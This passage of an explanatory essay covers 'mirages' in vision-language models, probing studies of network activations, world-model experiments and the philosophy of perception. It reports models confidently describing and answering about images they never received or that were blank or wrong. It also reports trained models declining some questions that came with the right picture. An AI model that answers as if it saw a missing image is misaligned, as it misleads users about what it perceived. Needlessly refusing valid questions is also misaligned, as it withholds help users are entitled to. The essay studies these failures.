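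Models can still use images, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. On the remaining questions of a general academic test, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1 percent with images, so it almost certainly used them. On what remained of the microscopy test, however, it scored 15.4 percent, which is worse than random guessing. The most likely reason is that it often gave the same wrong answer with the image as it had without it.

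GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess. On the academic test, its accuracy was lower with these instructions in 23 of 30 categories and higher in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess relies cautiously on the question, whereas a model in a mirage also draws on subtler patterns it has learned to associate with such images. This is possible, but they compared the two conditions in only one model, and telling a model to guess could lower its accuracy in other ways, such as by discouraging long reasoning.

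### Looking for mirages inside a model

Researchers can look for signs of a mirage in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. They train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to predict some fact from these numbers. Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes to test whether something like a mirage also occurs when a model does receive the image.

Researchers asked two open models, Ovis and Qwen, several wordings of each question, with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it was nearly the same as the answer given without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said, without the image, that it needed one. They then trained probes to tell the two kinds apart, using pairs of answers about the same image, one of each kind. The best simple probe of the models' main stream of activations was right 72 percent of the time for Ovis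 and 61 percent for Qwen, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored 65 percent for Ovis and 52 percent for Qwen.

Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 92 and 77 percent. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the labels already depend on how much the answers with and without the image differ. The labels are also the same whether a model ignored the image or used it and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway.

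Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on a radiology test whose questions contain few clues, so a model would have had to invent the visual content. They present the distinction as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational.

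Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. Suppose that a model learns from questions about the colour of lemons, and that 95 percent of the lemons are yellow and the rest green. A model that ignores the pictures and always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits per question,

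while a model that uses the pictures perfectly has a loss of zero. Training therefore rewards the use of pictures by only 0.29 bits, compared with a full bit if half the lemons were green. Ordinary training sets also contain no questions with missing or unrelated pictures, so nothing in the training determines what the model should do with them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had received the picture that the question makes most likely.

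### Have later models stopped doing this?

Some companies had noticed the problem before the Mirage study. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a test that asked models about charts with the charts removed. An earlier model, o3, gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. But Asadi and colleagues found high rates of such answers in GPT-5 with other questions and settings, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on others.

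Han and colleagues removed the images from their laboratory questions and counted how often a model withheld an answer because the image was missing:

| Model | Correct with images (%) | Correct without images (%) | Withheld an answer because the image was missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6 | 20.9 | 3.0 |

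Safety filters blocked 500 of Claude's answers with images, so its score in that column is a poor measure of how well it interprets them. Across all 28 models, only 9.2 percent of responses withheld an answer because the image was missing. We can't treat the other 90.8 percent as mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer, and a guess with a warning about the missing image counted as one. GPT-6 Astra refused half the questions and was right on about 38 percent of the rest, so it probably withheld answers mostly where the text gave little help, rather than at random.

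A blank or unrelated picture is harder for a model to detect than a missing one. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, each question in four versions: with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. Even the model with the lowest mirage rate answered about 76 percent of the questions that had an unsuitable picture.

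Training can reduce the problem considerably. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to decline questions that came with blank or wrong pictures. The models produced mirages for 45 to 88 percent of such pictures before training and for 3 to 18 percent afterwards. Mirages about blank pictures disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. However, training also made the models decline some questions with the right picture. One model declined between 3.5 and 25 percent of these, depending on the training run.

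### Is a mirage like filling-in?

If a model answers as though it saw the picture that the question makes most likely, this seems similar to what the brain does at the blind spot. In both cases, earlier learning supplies what the input lacks, and nothing in the result shows where it came from. The confidence is also similar, since people slightly prefer a disc whose centre lies in the blind spot to one they see in full.

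The brain has much more information to work with than a model that is given no picture. It fills the gap in what the eye detects by continuing the stripes around it, so two people looking at the same wall will see much the same pattern. The model has only the question and whatever it learned in training, which is why one model could describe a kidney and another a heart.

A person with their eyes shut doesn't believe they are looking at a kitchen. The closest human parallel to a vision-language model's mirage is Anton's syndrome, a rare condition in which people blinded by damage to the visual cortex deny that they are blind and describe surroundings they can't see. The parallel is imperfect because these patients have lost part of the system that would normally register the absence of sight. The model has no such damage. Its input is plainly different when there are no image tokens, and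 a little training was enough to stop mirages about blank pictures. At the human blind spot, by contrast, no signal marks the gap, and people go on seeing stripes there after they have learned about it.

The evidence for filling-in also includes brain recordings and after-effects as well as people's reports, whereas most of the evidence for mirages is text that a model produced. A model can write "the image shows" without having formed anything like an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no trace of mirages in the vision encoder but did find one in the language model. If later experiments confirm that some models form false images internally, mirages will more closely resemble filling-in, though this still won't show that the models experience anything.

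### Board states and maps

Experiments on simpler networks show that text can teach a network about more than words, even though models can do well on questions from their wording alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on records of the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. The network received only sequences of moves, such as "E3", with no rules or picture of a board, and learned to predict the next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

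A probe classified each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe registered a flipped disc. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it used this information to make its predictions.

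The comparison with an untrained network guards against a version of Newman's objection. If researchers may use any probe they like, they can find almost any structure in almost any network, just as they can always define a relation that arranges four objects in a ring. A finding is informative only if the probe is simple, works on cases it wasn't trained on, and fails on networks that haven't learned the task.

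Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found maps in the Llama 2 family of language models. A simple probe of the activations for a place name could estimate the latitude and longitude of places it hadn't been trained on. It captured about 90 percent of the variation across the world but did much worse within New York City. Such a map comes partly from people's tendency to mention nearby places together, as they do Lisbon and Porto. Networks that learn from pictures also go beyond what each picture contains. In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues found that an image generator trained on flat pictures represented which parts of a scene were near and which were far. When they altered this representation, the layout of the generated scene changed.

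Such models can be badly wrong and still perform well. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained impossible streets, some of which ran over others. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Networks trained on random routes handled detours better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because their training data included more of the mistakes a driver has to recover from.

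Under Zhu's broad definition, a world-model only has to capture some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, so even the faulty map of Manhattan counts. The theorems about competent agents concern a stronger kind of world-model, one that gives accurate probabilities for the results of actions. The taxi networks lack this kind of model and fail at the tasks that would require it.

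### Do different networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text or pictures. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same things, so a network that learns which events tend to occur together might recover the same structure from either.

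Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using about a thousand pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented as most similar. They then measured how much the two groups overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest was only about 16 percent, compared with about 1 percent by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 16 percent means that the networks' representations largely agree, with some noise, or mostly disagree.

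Critics have since weakened the case. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. With a correction for this, agreement about the overall arrangement of items largely disappears, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remains. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap falls sharply when there are millions of pictures instead of a thousand. In the smaller set, the nearest neighbour of a lemon may be the only other fruit. The larger set contains many photographs of lemons, and the one closest to a given lemon mostly differs from network to network.

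The surviving agreement is only about broad categories, but it is still evidence that text and pictures share some structure, as we would expect on the structure view. It is weaker evidence that this structure exists independently of us, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and both reflect what people notice. A better test would compare networks trained on data that no human had labelled, from sensors that no human had aimed.

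### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth show how much someone can learn about a quality without the sense that detects it. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar pairs of colours were from the colours' names alone. Many blind participants' judgments produced an arrangement like the colour wheel, with orange between red and yellow.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to agree on the usual colour of objects such as bananas. But the two groups reasoned alike about why things have colours. Both thought two fruits of the same kind were more likely to share a colour than two cars of the same kind, and they gave similar explanations. They reasoned the same way about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island, so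 the blind participants weren't just repeating phrases they had heard.

Brain imaging suggests that sighted people have a kind of knowledge about colour that blind people lack. Xiaoying Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that one region of the temporal lobe represented the colours of fruit and vegetables in both blind and sighted people. A colour-sensitive region of visual cortex represented these colours only in sighted people.

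Language models trained only on text also acquire some of this structure. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that such models arranged colour terms in a way that partly matched how people perceive the colours, with a closer match for warm colours than for cool ones. This shows that language can transmit the relations between colours to a learner that cannot detect light. The models may still know less about yellow than a blind person, who can pick up a lemon, smell it and taste it, and ask a friend whether it is ripe.

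This result fits Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* that a blind person could know the whole of physics, although sighted people know something that a blind person doesn't. Naive realists can accept the comparison too. In their view, a blind person lacks contact with the colours themselves, and no amount of information about how colours relate to one another would supply it.

### Would wider senses, a body or the power to act bring an agent closer?

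If "direct" perception means perception with no causal steps, neither machines nor people can have it. Lidar adds a step, because it has to send out light before it can detect the reflection, and a robot hand detects a lemon through pressure sensors, wires and converters. A camera does shorten the causal chain for a model that would otherwise rely on text, because the information no longer has to pass through someone else who perceived the scene and described it.

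If "direct" means "without inference", extra senses can help with particular facts. Lidar measures distances that a camera's software would have to estimate from assumptions about size. The measurement still depends on some assumptions, such as that the light came straight back, so a mirror can make it wrong. Movement can also help, since an agent approaching an object can tell when it will arrive from how fast the object's image grows. But even a mobile robot with lidar, radar and a good hand would have to infer that an object is a lemon from its shape, colour and feel.

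Under Genone's definition, what matters is whether an agent perceives a thing only by perceiving something else. A language model that receives the sentence "there is a lemon on the table" is at best like someone who reads about a fire in a newspaper. It may get the fact right, but it doesn't perceive the lemon. But a robot with a camera pointed at the lemon contains no inner viewer that looks at the camera's picture, so if the robot perceives anything, it perceives the lemon. Naive realists would also require the lemon to be part of the robot's experience, and no experiment described here shows that any machine has experiences.

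A body may matter for this kind of direct perception. On O'Regan and Noë's account, a robot that explores a kitchen could perceive a lemon in a way that a model with one photograph could not. Zhu points out that text also describes actions and their consequences, so a model can learn something about acting from it. But reading about how a lemon's image changes as you approach it doesn't give a model the ability to approach one.

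Lastly, people sometimes call perception direct to mean that it shows things as they are. More senses and more actions give an agent more ways to discover its mistakes, as the agent with the lens cap did, but only if it uses them well. Han and colleagues let eleven models search the web while answering the laboratory questions, and ten of them could also run code to enlarge or measure parts of the images. All eleven scored higher with these tools, by between 0.1 percentage points (GPT-6 Astra) and 8.9 (Qwen3.8 Flash). With the tools, the models corrected 708 wrong answers but got 250 questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. In nearly half of the new errors that the researchers classified, the model had the evidence it needed but gave too much weight to something it had found elsewhere.
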